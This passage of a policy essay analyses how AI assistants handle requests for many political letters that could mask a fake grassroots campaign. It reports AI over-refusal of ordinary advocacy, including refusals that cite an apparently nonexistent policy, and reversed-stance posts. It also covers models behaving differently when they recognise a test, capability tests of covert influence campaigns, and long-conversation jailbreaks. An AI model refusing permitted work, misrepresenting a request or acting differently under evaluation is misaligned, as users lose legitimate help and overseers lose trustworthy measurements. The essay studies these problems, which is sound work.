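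An identity check would work better against the foreign operator than against the consultancy. It shows who holds the account but not who is paying them, so a consultancy with an office and a tax number would pass easily. The French advertising agency was also a real company. A light check might not stop the foreign operator either, since Claude is not available in Iran and the Iranian state-aligned users got past the restrictions with VPNs and foreign phone numbers.

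The main difficulty with treating these methods as suspicious is that a dissident in Iran would have to use them too. Stricter identity checks would make matters worse. A state can find someone abroad with a valid passport to open an account, but a dissident who submits a passport could go to prison if the company loses the record in a breach or hands it over under legal pressure. People with less to fear, such as a developer's employee who opposes the data center, may also have good reasons to stay anonymous.

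Requiring verification before helping with political writing therefore seems unwise. Verification is easier to justify as an optional route to riskier functions, such as submitting comments automatically. Even then, an established campaign would qualify sooner than five neighbours who formed a group last week.

### Weighing the two mistakes

The probability of harm is not enough by itself to justify either helping or refusing. Anthropic also asks Claude to consider how severe and reversible the harm would be, how many people it would affect, and how much Claude's help would add to what is freely available.

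A refusal prevents less harm if the requester can go elsewhere, and many can. According to Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026), Anthropic has seen actors move to open-source models when its safeguards caused too much friction, and Mali's government ended up running a surveillance platform locally with other models. Refusing still has some effect, because some people give up or lose time. And if every company helped because its competitors would, that shared reasoning would be part of why help was available elsewhere.

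An assistant also contributes most to a covert campaign by making many messages look unconnected. Anyone can write one letter against a data center, but making 50 of them look unconnected is tedious by hand. In the Kenyan case, Anthropic judged that the model's main value lay in volume and the appearance of authenticity.

A made-up calculation shows how these considerations interact. Suppose one sender in ten is covert, helping an honest organiser has a benefit of 1, and helping to mislead the board has a harm of 20. The assistant could write the 50 letters as asked, refuse, or write a form letter with blanks for each neighbour's name and reasons. Suppose also that, compared with the 50 letters, the form letter gives honest organisers 90% of the benefit and covert senders a fifth of the harmful help.

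| Response | Average net benefit if help adds a quarter of the harm | Average net benefit if help adds all of the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Write the 50 letters as asked | 0.40 | −1.10 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 |
| Write a form letter with blanks | 0.71 | 0.41 |

In the first column, most covert senders would have got the letters anyway, and even writing them as asked is better than refusing. In the second, the assistant is their only source, and writing the letters as asked is clearly worse than refusing. The form letter is the best option in both columns, so the assistant doesn't have to work out how easily a covert sender could get the letters elsewhere.

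This result depends heavily on the guess that blanks remove four-fifths of the harm. If the assistant is the only source, the form letter is better than refusing as long as it removes at least about 60% of the harm. The reduction might be smaller than that for an operator with a voter file and a second model to fill in the blanks. The form letter would then be worse than a refusal if the harm is as great as assumed here, though the number 20 is just as uncertain as the others.

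If the assistant controls a browser and the user wants it to submit the letters, it can reasonably decline even when its suspicion would not justify refusing to write them. It would be sending the letters as well as writing them, and entering 50 names in an official form is harder to undo than writing a draft. An organiser also loses little if each neighbour has to submit their own letter.

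## Ways to respond, and how well models manage them

An assistant can do most of what an organiser needs without including the 50 invented residents. Some ways of doing this help the consultancy and the foreign operator much more than others do.

### One letter, a template or a list of arguments

The simplest response is one good letter for everyone to sign:

> We ask the board to vote against rezoning the [road] site for a data center. The homes around it rely on private wells, and the applicant has not said how much groundwater the cooling system would use [check this in the application]. Please postpone the vote until an independent engineer has estimated the effect on those wells.

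The organiser could take this door to door the same evening. The assistant added the note in brackets because it hasn't read the application, and an error would embarrass everyone who signed.

A covert operator can still use one good letter. The consultancy loses almost nothing, since its signers are real and it wants to hide only its client. The foreign operator could send the letter under a single false name, which would mislead the board about one resident instead of 50, or paste it into another model and ask for 49 variations.

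A template leaves more of the writing to the neighbours:

> My name is [name] and I live on [street]. I oppose the rezoning because [your reason, in your own words]. [If you like, say how the site would affect your home or work.]

A letter with blanks to fill in suits an organiser whose neighbours have different reasons but little time. It can fail if people skip the blanks or send the letter with the brackets still in it. A foreign operator can use a second model to fill in the blanks, but if the operator asks the same assistant to fill them in for 50 invented people, the request is no longer ambiguous.

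The assistant could also sort the arguments by the concerns residents have raised, without writing a letter. If the organiser says people are worried about wells and trucks, the assistant could set out the best case on each, the facts to check and the developer's likely reply. The neighbours would then write their own letters and be better prepared for questions at the hearing. But this is the least useful response for someone who finds writing hard, which is often why people ask for help.

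The list should include only concerns that residents have voiced, or mark the others as suggestions. Otherwise the board may hear a concern, such as noise from cooling fans, that came from the assistant and not from residents. An operator could divide the list among fake accounts as talking points, but would still need a person or another model to write the posts. A user who asks which type of resident would sound most convincing making each argument is asking the assistant to design personas, unless the user is an organiser choosing real speakers for a hearing.

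### Letters from the neighbours' own notes

Suppose one neighbour's notes read "well ran low summer 2023, two kids, don't trust the company". The assistant could write:

> Our well ran low in the summer of 2023, and we have two children at home. I do not trust the company's assurances about water, and I ask you to vote no.

The organiser gets the 50 different letters originally requested, and each is true if the notes are. The main risk is that the model may invent details to make a letter more moving, such as a child carrying buckets, much as the merger website's tool invented a memory of being out of work for Rachel Antell. Every fact in a letter should come from the notes, even if that leaves some letters only two sentences long. If 20 neighbours gave the same reason, their letters should look alike.

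This response is also the most useful to a dishonest requester. An operator that makes up 50 sets of notes gets back 50 polished letters in fluent English. Drafting from notes therefore makes most sense when there are other signs that the neighbours are real, such as notes that are uneven, contradict each other or include a few supporters of the project. An operator could fake those details too, but few would bother unless they knew an assistant looked for them.

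### A line about the organiser and a question about the signers

Any of these letters can end with a line such as "This letter is part of a campaign organised by [group] and paid for by [name, if anyone]." Adding it is very little trouble for an honest group. Naming the funder is useful because a consultancy can give its campaign a neighbourly name, and the board would learn nothing about the client from that name alone.

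The consultancy can easily delete the disclosure line, so including it mainly helps with people who had not thought about disclosure or who would hesitate to remove it. If the user asks the assistant to remove the line so that the board won't know who is involved, the assistant should decline.

The assistant can also ask who will sign the letters. The answer is a poor test of honesty, so it works better to ask while offering a draft: "Here is a version your neighbours can adapt. If you send me a few lines from each person, I can draft their letters individually." The organiser can use the draft straight away and doesn't have to prove anything.

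Asking a question fails if the assistant then waits for a reply, particularly in an automated pipeline where nobody is there to give one. It can also fail if the assistant accepts the answer too readily. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, a technical report on two versions of one model, found that Mythos 5.1 accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than the earlier Opus 5. That finding comes from a general audit of the model's behaviour, not from requests for letters, but "my neighbours have all agreed" is also an unverifiable claim of authorisation.

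### Refusing only the invented residents

If the user insists on made-up people, the assistant can refuse that part and help with the rest. It might say, "I can't make up residents for letters to a real board, because the board would count them as real people. I can draft letters for anyone who plans to sign." This doesn't accuse the organiser, who may have 50 real neighbours and just have worded the request carelessly. The teacher who wants letters for a mock hearing can explain that and get letters from invented residents, marked as a classroom exercise.

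Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 doing something similar. When a user asked for a novel's scene involving a deceptive phone call about polling locations, the model wrote the scene but left out the caller's script, which would have worked just as well on a real voter.

In another of Anthropic's tests, a user asked several times, with different justifications, for a list of supporters with fabricated identities. The model kept refusing, but its refusals described how somebody could put such a list together. The same could happen with the 50 letters if a model declined to invent residents but then explained that a convincing set would need a range of ages, streets and occupations. A short refusal avoids giving the user this help.

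These responses combine easily. A good first reply to the request for 50 letters would probably provide the template with the line about the organiser and offer to work from notes, without refusing anything, since the user may never have wanted letters from fictional neighbours.

### When the assistant can also send the letters

When an assistant only writes text, a person still has to post or send it, and may notice a mistake or decide against it first. An agent, meaning an assistant that can use tools such as a browser or an email account, may post or send the text itself. Tech Policy Press noted in June that increasingly autonomous agents could make deceptive campaigns much cheaper to run.

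The user's permission is also no longer enough, because an organiser can authorise an agent to use the organiser's email account but not to speak for 50 other people. If the county's form asks commenters to confirm that they are residents, an agent that ticks the box 50 times is making the false statements itself.

Unlike a chatbot, an agent could check consent by emailing each draft to the neighbour named on it and submitting only the letters they approve. This would catch anyone who had copied names from a voter file, provided the agent used contact details that really belonged to those people, but not a foreign operator that had set up 50 mailboxes of its own. Still, the agent would have at least partly checked the organiser's assurance, and honest neighbours would only have to click a link.

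When and how messages are sent can also reveal covert influence. A genuine organiser has little reason to care if 50 letters arrive in the same ten minutes. An instruction to spread them over four days and send them from different addresses so that they look unrelated is part of a deception. An agent can only notice such instructions if it sees the whole job. If one agent divides the work among 50 others, each may see only a request for a letter from a retired nurse, so the agent in charge has to judge whether the campaign is deceptive.

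Anthropic has tested whether its models could run a covert campaign by themselves. In the first version of the test, summarized in *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, the models used simulated social media tools in an environment that included moderators and opponents. One scenario was a fake grassroots campaign to discourage a candidate's supporters from voting, and the other was an effort to inflame divisions between demographic groups. To measure ability rather than willingness, Anthropic used versions of the models with reduced safety training and scored them on the share of 70 success criteria they met.

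| Share of criteria met | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discouraging voters | 41.8% | 54.4% | 59.5% |
| Inflaming divisions | 34.0% | 33.7% | 42.1% |

With its normal training, Mythos Preview refused both scenarios from the start and completed almost nothing. Anthropic concluded in April that, even without safeguards, its best models would still need substantial human direction to run such a campaign.

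By September this test was no longer informative. A version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation, but Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appeared too easy to show further progress and the targets were simulated people. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, rates that model slightly below Mythos 5.1 on the same test.

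The refusals are encouraging, but both scenarios openly describe wrongdoing, and an agent asked to "submit these 50 comments for our members" would not have that clue.

### How Claude models score on election requests

Anthropic's models now make almost no mistakes on simpler requests, by the company's own standard. In April, Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all 600 of Anthropic's election prompts, half of them harmful and half legitimate, and Sonnet 4.6 to all but about one (99.8%). Both did worse in simulated conversations that imitated the step-by-step tactics of an influence operation. Opus 4.7 handled 94% of these appropriately and Sonnet 4.6 90%.

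In July, Anthropic introduced a new set of multi-turn election conversations, on which Opus 5 gave fewer failed and borderline responses than Opus 4.8. The September results for five models, tested without the standing instructions that Anthropic adds in its consumer app, were:

| Model | Harmful requests declined | Legitimate requests refused | Multi-turn conversations handled appropriately |
|---|---|---|---|
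| Mythos 5.1 | 99.67% | 0% | 90% (± 5) |
| Opus 5 | 100% | 0.17% | 91% (± 4) |
| Sonnet 5 | 100% | 0% | 91% (± 4) |
| Fable 5 | 100% | 0% | 88% (± 6) |
| Mythos 5 | 100% | 0% | 93% (± 5) |

The differences in the last column are too small to rank the models. There is also no sign that the problem is going away, though Anthropic used different conversations in April. Opus 5.5, released later in September, did slightly worse than Opus 5 on elections, but within the margin of error. Anthropic also reports that Opus 5.5 regressed in multi-turn tests of influence operations.

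The app's standing instructions made no clear difference either. In the longer conversations, Sonnet 5 fell from 91% to 87% with them and Fable 5 rose from 88% to 93%, but both changes could be due to chance. This is a little surprising, because the same kind of instructions greatly improved the models' handling of long conversations about self-harm.

A 90% score is weaker protection than it sounds because an operator can try again. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, an operator who made ten attempts would succeed at least once about 65% of the time. Real attempts are not independent. A model that resists an approach once will probably resist it again, but an operator can also learn from each failure. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Claude will tell you how to manipulate an election*, reports that journalists got the older Opus 4.6 to produce a plan for a covert election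 operation after a very long conversation.

The figures for legitimate requests also depend on which requests Anthropic chooses. Mythos 5 refused none of the 300 legitimate election prompts but 5.1% of the prompts in a separate test of political even-handedness, where Mythos 5.1 refused 2.1%. Some of those refusals may have been justified, but the contrast suggests that a zero refusal rate on one set of prompts is weak evidence of how a model handles other kinds of political writing.

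### An outside test of OpenAI's models

There is less independent evidence. In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models from six developers against the published behaviour guidelines of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. For each of 46 rules in OpenAI's Model Spec, they had a model write test prompts and kept 20 per rule. AI models, including GPT-4.1 itself, then judged whether each answer followed the rule.

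OpenAI's GPT-4.1 followed the Model Spec in 74% or 79% of cases on average (the paper gives both figures). It scored below its average on the rule against manipulating political views, which at the time allowed persuasion aimed at a broad audience but not at specific people or groups. OpenAI's models tended to do better at presenting varied political opinions and at refusing without being judgemental.

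This is some evidence that the rule on manipulation was harder for the model to follow than most. The researchers chose prompts of varying difficulty to draw out both good and bad answers, so the failure rate in the test doesn't measure how often GPT-4.1 helped real manipulators in ordinary use. With 20 prompts per rule, a score of 70% would be compatible with a true rate from about 50% to 85%.

The judges also made mistakes. On a rule about preventing imminent harm, they marked models down for explaining how to perform CPR, because the rule's wording favoured generic advice and disclaimers. A judge could apply a rule about political manipulation just as literally and fail a letter about farmland for mentioning farmers. GPT-4.1 is also several generations old, so the result is better evidence of how hard the rule is to follow than of how ChatGPT behaves now.

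### Equal help for left and right

A model could follow every rule on deception and still distort the debate by writing better letters for one side. Anthropic tests for this with 1,350 pairs of prompts across 150 topics, each pair requesting the same task from opposing political positions. Another Claude model grades whether the two answers are comparable in depth and quality. In April, Opus 4.7 scored 95% and Sonnet 4.6 scored 96%. In September, without the app's instructions, Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3%, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. Anthropic says part of the gain came from fairer treatment of requests to persuade the user of a position, the requests in the test most similar to writing advocacy.

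Anthropic counts refusals separately, which is necessary because a model that refused everyone would treat both sides alike. But the headline score doesn't show which side the errors favoured. A score of 98.3% means about 23 pairs were unequal. These would be noise if they split evenly between the two sides, but a small, consistent bias if they all favoured one. Another weakness is that the grader is a Claude model, which may share the blind spots of the model it grades.

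*Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), from the machine-run site The Stochastic Parrot, describes an outside check made after Anthropic reported a 99% even-handedness score for its newest models in October. The site gave 36 mirrored pairs of prompts to two Claude models and two models from other developers. A judge from outside Anthropic rated the Claude models even-handed on 34 to 36 of the pairs. When the site repeated some of the prompts, it found stronger evidence of unequal answers from OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna than from Claude, which it retested on one pair.

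The test is too small to confirm or contradict Anthropic's figure, because even a score of 36 out of 36 would be compatible with a true rate of about 90%. The test does make a large imbalance in those two Claude models less likely.

None of these tests shows whether a model is equally suspicious of both sides. A model might write equally good letters for both and still question only one side's requests. A direct check would send the request for 50 letters hundreds of times, half opposing the data center and half supporting it, and count how often the model refuses, asks who will sign or adds a line about the organiser. Small differences could affect many people, since Anthropic found that about 10% of US conversations on Claude.ai on Election Day touched on politics.

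### What "harmful" and "legitimate" leave untested

Anthropic's single-turn test can only use prompts that people can classify in advance, which rules out the 50 letters. A score of 100% shows that a model can distinguish election misinformation from ordinary campaign content, but not how it responds to a request that could be for either.

The test also has only two right answers, to help or to decline, so it can't distinguish between offering a template and ending the conversation with a refusal, or between a letter drafted from real notes and one about a fictional nurse. Anthropic's descriptions of individual conversations are more informative here than its percentages, but the company chose which conversations to describe.

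Labels also go out of date. When Anthropic began this kind of testing in 2024, its rules forbade campaigning for a candidate, so a request for campaign content would presumably have counted as harmful. In April 2026 it counted as legitimate. A model trained on the old labels would wrongly refuse such requests under the new ones, while a model trained on the new labels would be marked as too permissive under the old ones.

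A better test for ambiguous requests would change one detail at a time. It could start with the plain request for 50 letters, then add a named residents' association, then real notes, then an instruction to make the letters look unconnected. A good model should become more helpful or more careful as the evidence changes, but switching the letters from opposing the data center to supporting it should make no difference. Graders could score each answer twice, once for how much it helps an organiser and once for how much work it leaves an operator to do. They would still need to agree on how to weigh the two scores, but separate scores would make any disagreement visible in a way that a single label would not.

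Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cites Anthropic's finding that in 43% of its behavioural audits of Mythos 5.2, and 32% of those of Opus 5, the model internally treated the situation as a test in a way that shaped a substantive choice. Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this changes the model's behaviour, so outsiders don't know how far to discount the results. These audits were not about elections, but a blunt one-sentence request for election misinformation probably looks more like a test than most real requests do.

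Outsiders often have only the company's documents to rely on. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compared that card with earlier ones and with those of OpenAI and Google. It assessed how transparent and verifiable the reporting was, but did not test the models. Anthropic has published the prompts and method for its even-handedness test, so anyone can repeat it.

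### What refusal achieves when other models are available

If an assistant recognises the foreign operator and refuses, the operator can go to another company's assistant or run an open-weight model on its own machines, where nobody can refuse or close the account. If it does, the refusal reduces the harm only to the extent that it delays the operator or the other model writes less effective content.

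For letters to a county board, that difference is small. In 2020, legislators replied to letters written by GPT-3 almost as often as to letters written by students, and anyone can now download a much better model. The best assistant might write a more graceful letter about groundwater, but the board is counting how many residents write in.

Refusal probably works better on less committed people. A resident tempted to add a few neighbours' names without asking them may stop when an assistant refuses and explains why. A small consultancy may decide that setting up its own model isn't worth it for one client. An AI company can't easily measure this effect because it can see when users rephrase a request, but not whether those who leave have given up or gone elsewhere.

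Refusing also achieves more when the request is for an agent. In April, even Anthropic's best models needed substantial human direction to run a covert campaign, and its weaker ones completed less of the work. If a capable agent refuses, an operator therefore can't easily replace it until a model that anyone can download does the job as well.

Refusing can also make operators harder to detect, because one who moves to a private machine no longer leaves the company prompts, payment details and uploaded plans. Anthropic says it has used cases from its own service to strengthen its safeguards and has shared intelligence from them with authorities and other companies. This is a reason not to treat every refusal as a success, but a poor reason to write the fake letters. The company would be helping to mislead this board in the hope of catching the operator later, and investigators can already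 learn a lot from requests that the model refused.

Users can turn to other models, which weakens the case for refusing doubtful requests more than the case for refusing clear ones. When the assistant can't tell who is asking, a refusal deprives an honest organiser of help and may barely hinder a covert operator, who can get the text elsewhere. When the user has said that the residents don't exist and the board must not find out, refusing harms no honest user, so even a small chance of stopping the letters justifies it. A human ghostwriter would also be right to turn that job down, even knowing that someone else would take it.

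## Free-expression objections and the replies

Rules meant to stop covert influence by consultancies and foreign operators can also stop people who have a right to speak and good reason to hide their names. Critics add that AI companies write these rules vaguely, and that a few companies should not decide who gets help with a campaign. These objections are stronger against broad limits on political writing than against a refusal to write messages from made-up residents.

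### The right to leave a leaflet unsigned

On April 27, 1988, Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets against a school tax at a public meeting in Westerville, Ohio. She had written them on her home computer and paid a printer for extra copies. Some carried her name, and others were signed only "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers". Ohio required campaign literature to name the person responsible for it, so the state's elections commission fined her $100.

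In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the U.S. Supreme Court held 7–2 that Ohio's ban on anonymous leaflets violated the First Amendment. The majority reasoned that some people can criticise the powerful only if they stay anonymous, and that others fear readers will prejudge an argument by its author. It added that readers learn little about whether a leaflet is right from the name of a private citizen they don't know.

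The justices relied partly on Talley v. California (1960), which struck down a Los Angeles ban on anonymous handbills. The handbills urged a boycott of merchants accused of discriminatory hiring. The justices also cited the Federalist Papers, in which Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay argued for the US Constitution under the name "Publius". The FEC, the agency that enforces federal campaign-finance law, quotes the opinion's description of anonymity as "a shield from the tyranny of the majority".

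McIntyre's experience shows why someone might want anonymity. Five months after the tax finally passed, a school official who had supported it filed the complaint against her.

The tradition was mixed. Justice Scalia (1995), dissenting in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Comm'n*, pointed out that every state except California had some law of the kind the Court was striking down. Still, an assistant that demanded a name before helping with a political letter would turn away people whom US law has protected for decades.

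The reply to this objection is that Ohio had a separate rule against lying about who was speaking, which forbade campaigners to "falsely identify the source of a statement" or to issue statements in another person's name without permission. The U.S. Supreme Court mentioned this rule as one of the more direct ways Ohio could fight fraud but did not decide whether it was constitutional, so the case leaves room for such bans. However, in 2012 the Court held in United States v. Alvarez that a statement does not lose all protection merely because it is false.

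### Withholding one name and inventing fifty

The U.S. Supreme Court quoted a New York court's remark about readers of anonymous writing: "They can see it is anonymous. They know it is anonymous." A board can see that a letter is unsigned and so give it less weight, but it has no such warning when the letter is written in the name of an invented nurse and includes made-up details such as her street and private well.

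The distinction between unsigned speech and speech under a false name is not enough to separate legitimate advocacy from covert influence. Post and Nunziato draw this distinction in *Anonymous Political Speech*, where they count fictitious names with false ones, but they observe that both kinds of speech can shield unpopular speakers. "Publius" was a false name, but it misled hardly anyone because readers of the time recognised Roman pen names. It also understated the number of authors, since three people wrote under it, whereas the 50 letters would present one author as 50 people.

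McIntyre's plural signature, "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers", is a harder case because she acted alone except for help from her son and a friend, who put some leaflets on windshields. An assistant would be mistaken to refuse to use it, though it might hesitate under Anthropic's rule against misleading people about "how widely a view is held". The phrase gives no number, and few voters would have changed their estimate of the opposition because of it. A rule against deception about source should require a specific false impression that the audience is likely to rely on, such as the one 50 named residents would give the board.

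The argument that a stranger's name adds little is stronger for a leaflet than for a letter to a county board. McIntyre's readers could judge her argument against the tax without knowing who wrote it, but a board also reads letters to gauge how many residents hold a view.

A right to anonymity can coexist with a rule against faking the number of supporters, as the secret ballot shows. The justices called the ballot perhaps the best example of the tradition of anonymity they were defending. Election officials check that each voter is eligible and votes only once, while keeping only the choice secret. A county clerk could similarly confirm that 50 signers live in the county, then pass their letters to the board without names.

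This would not help everyone. A resident who works for the county may not trust its clerk, and an Iranian dissident has nobody safe to ask. They can still argue anonymously, but they cannot prove how many others agree, which is a real loss for a persecuted movement with thousands of members. That loss would not justify inventing members, because a government could use the same method to invent supporters of its own.

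An assistant can apply this distinction fairly easily. It can write a letter that is unsigned, uses an obvious pen name, or begins "I work for the developer and could lose my job for writing this". It can't check that this employee exists, but one person's account of themselves is different from a request to make up 50 people.

The right McIntyre won is a poor fit for hidden funders such as the consultancy's client. The majority stressed that Ohio's ban reached individuals "acting independently and using only their own modest resources", and distinguished the case from an earlier decision upholding disclosure of campaign spending. Small donors have a better claim, because they can face retaliation too. In NAACP v. Alabama (1958), the Court stopped Alabama from forcing the NAACP to hand over its membership list.

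Anthropic's ban on intentionally concealing sponsorship sets no minimum amount. Read literally, it might cover a developer's employee who gives the residents' group $100 and asks it to keep the gift quiet. Federal campaign law generally requires political committees to name only donors who give more than $200. An AI company could adopt a similar threshold, or at least say that its concern is with hiding whoever pays for most of a campaign.

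### What small groups lose

Another objection is that a restriction applied equally to a property developer and to five neighbours favours the developer, who can afford to hire writers instead.

This is a good argument against OpenAI's limits on campaign messages. If McIntyre were fighting the school tax today, she could probably ask ChatGPT for one leaflet, but not for separate versions for parents and pensioners, because the tax was a ballot measure and OpenAI forbids tailored campaign messages about those. The other side could pay a consultant to write both versions by hand. Neither side would be deceiving anyone, so the rule would only make honest campaigning harder for the person with less money.

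The same argument is a weak objection to an assistant's refusal to invent people. A neighbourhood group's main asset is its real neighbours, and a board that has learned to expect fakes gives their letters less weight. If invented residents were acceptable, the richer side could produce more of them.

Even under a good rule, enforcement mistakes would still hurt small groups more. An agency with a business contract may have someone to call when the company closes its account, while an organiser with a hearing in a few days may get only an automated email. A company that wants to be fair to small groups should offer human review in time for such deadlines.

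### Vague rules and what the audits found

If a company forbids "misinformation" without defining it, the rule can favour one viewpoint even though it mentions none. Someone has to decide case by case what the word covers, and people tend to be stricter about claims they dislike. Models learn partly from people's judgements, so they can pick up the same bias.

The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University that campaigns for free expression, has examined both AI companies' policies and their chatbots' responses. Its first audit, *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI* (2024), concluded that the policies were vague and expansive. A passage reproduced in a post of the same title on The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, reports that chatbots refused more than 40% of the prompts. The chatbots were also generally willing to argue one side of some topics but not the other, though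 the researchers called their evidence for this anecdotal.

Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi (2025) repeated the exercise for the think tank with eight newer models. They gave each model 64 lawful but controversial prompts, on subjects such as reparations for slavery, transgender athletes and whether COVID-19 leaked from a laboratory. In 24, they asked for the arguments behind a position, and in the other 40 they asked for a Facebook post promoting one. They counted an answer that contradicted the request as a refusal, but not one that did the task and added counterarguments.

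| Model | Arguments accepted | Facebook posts accepted | All prompts accepted | Company's 2024 result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 100% | 100% | 100% | Not compared |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | 100% | 93% | 95% | Not compared |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 100% | 93% | 95% | Not compared |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 100% | 85% | 91% | 46% |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 100% | 68% | 80% | 71% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 79% | 80% | 80% | Not compared |
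| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 100% | 58% | 73% | 36% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B (Alibaba) | 75% | 40% | 53% | Not compared |

Claude explained every position it was asked about but declined about 17 of the 40 requests for posts. A single Facebook post for a user to publish is ordinary advocacy, so most of those refusals probably prevented no covert influence. They may reflect caution about text that is ready to publish, but fake speakers would be a better reason for caution.

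The figures are rough. Each model received each prompt once, in English, and the difference between GPT-5 and Claude is about four posts. The 2024 exercise also used fewer prompts. But Claude accepted none of the Facebook requests that year, and a rise from 0% to 58% is too large to be noise. All these models are now old, and Anthropic's more recent tests show far fewer refusals. Refusal rates change often enough that Dai, Lurie and colleagues built a system to track them on more than 400 issues (*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, 2025).

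A model can also restrict speech without refusing. In a companion study for The Future of Free Speech, Kevin Greene and Jacob Shapiro of Princeton University turned 50 news headlines into 264 questions of opinion and asked four models to argue both sides of each. No model refused, but when asked for a social media post arguing "no", GPT-4o and DeepSeek's V3 argued "yes" 22% of the time. When asked to argue "yes", GPT-4o argued "no" in 11% of its posts and V3 did so in 13%.

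Some of these reversals may be classification errors, because Greene and Shapiro used GPT-4o to classify the posts, and its labels matched those of human coders 89% of the time. Errors probably don't explain most of the reversals, since the same classifier labeled only 2% or 3% of Gemini's posts as taking the wrong side. A user who doesn't read closely can be worse off with a reversed post than with a refusal, as Rachel Antell nearly was with the merger letter.

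The largest differences in treatment may depend on which government a user wants to criticise. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, published in July 2026 by the Oversight Board, the body Meta set up to review its content decisions, tested 10 models. The models refused 14% of requests for flyers and poems criticising governments that permit free expression, and 34% of requests for those criticising governments that restrict it. The requests went from an Australian address to servers mostly in the United States, so the restrictive governments' laws did not apply.

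Some models refused to write a flyer criticising Xi Jinping or Mohammed bin Salman, citing an apparently nonexistent policy against criticising any named leader, but wrote the same flyer about Donald Trump or King Charles. The Oversight Board used few prompts and could not tell whether the cause was training data, deliberate restrictions or something else. Still, an exile who wants a flyer against a repressive government has an unusually strong claim to help, and the models seem to have been more likely to refuse that request.

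Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues found that seven of the eight companies had rules on disinformation, and that none of the seven fully explained which harms justified them. OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba did not define disinformation. Anthropic's definition was the most detailed, but some parts were more precise than others. Its ban on fake personas that mislead people about a text's origin can be applied mostly on the facts, but deciding what counts as "conspiratorial narratives" aimed at a group depends heavily on the reader's politics.

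Companies can best answer the charge of vagueness by writing narrower rules about the source of content, and xAI's policies came close to a test of this approach. xAI had no rule on disinformation, and Grok accepted all 64 prompts, but the company's terms prohibited users from misleading people about the "nature and source" of what the model produced. That rule was mainly about disclosing the use of AI. But it does show that a company can let users argue any side and still prohibit some deception about where the argument came from.

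### Who should decide

McIntyre's victory gives the organiser no right to ChatGPT's help, because the First Amendment restrains the government, not private companies. A company may also have speech rights of its own. The U.S. Supreme Court noted in McIntyre that a state cannot force a newspaper to print a candidate's reply to an editorial. The Court has not settled whether an AI company can claim the same freedom for what its models write.

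One objection is that a few AI companies may have too much power over political campaigning. A printer who refused a leaflet in 1988 affected one customer, who could go to another shop. If three or four companies supply most of the assistants people use, and all adopt similar rules, they can make a kind of campaigning harder across a whole country without anyone voting on it.

Competition weakens this objection but does not remove it. The organiser can also use the open-weight models that let a foreign operator get round a refusal, but is less likely to know how to run one and has less time to learn.

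Giving the decision to the government could be worse, since politicians have more at stake in campaign speech than most companies do. Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* describes Republican pressure on AI companies over chatbots' unflattering statements about the president. In March 2026, Democratic senator Mark Warner urged technology companies to do more against deceptive election content, according to Tech Policy Press. Warner's aim is easier to defend, but if the government had the power to correct chatbots, either party could use it.

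Free-speech groups have focused on this danger. In July 2026 The Future of Free Speech told the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, that the commission's proposed policy on "suppression of accuracy in AI systems" would violate the First Amendment. FIRE, the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, wants a law requiring federal officials to disclose their communications with chatbot companies about moderating content. Such a law would leave the companies free to set their own rules while letting users see which officials had pressured them.

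Companies can have responsibilities to users that no court would enforce. Under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, businesses should avoid infringing people's rights and address the harm they are involved in. Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights binds states and allows them to restrict expression only through a clear law, for a legitimate aim, and no more than necessary. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues apply the same tests to AI companies, but accept a detailed public policy in place of a law.

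The most useful test for the 50 letters is necessity, meaning whether something less restrictive would achieve the same end. A template with blanks for real neighbours often would, so an outright refusal is hard to justify unless the user insists on fake residents. The Oversight Board adds that users should learn when a law, a company policy or government pressure has affected an answer. An organiser who reads only "I can't help with political content" may give up without learning that the problem is the invented residents, which they could fix.

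In April 2026, Anthropic said it was working with The Future of Free Speech and two other organisations on a review of how its models handle freedom of expression. Such outside review addresses part of the complaint about power, provided the reviewers can publish findings the company dislikes.

Companies could also ask the public. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible answers to each prompt. A model then ranked the same answers according to OpenAI's Model Spec. People agreed with the model about 80% of the time on average. Disagreements clustered at the boundaries of acceptable speech, including political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories.

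This suggests that OpenAI's rules on political content match public opinion less well than, for example, its rules on honesty. The evidence is indirect, because participants never read the Model Spec and the comparison depended on a model's interpretation of it. OpenAI also held back from some changes, partly because participants had judged individual answers without considering risks such as mass manipulation. That reason is fair, because someone shown one letter from an invented nurse may see nothing wrong with it when the harm comes from the 49 others like it. But it also lets the company set aside public opinion on the subject where people most question its judgement.

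Polls on this question are mixed. In a May 2025 survey by FIRE, about 47% of respondents prioritized protecting free speech in politics, even if that meant tolerating some deceptive content. FIRE itself cites a 2023 Pew survey in which 55% of Americans supported government restrictions on false information online, even if they limited free expression somewhat. Neither survey question distinguished false claims from speakers who misrepresent who they are, and people might well answer differently about each.

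### When the company has a stake

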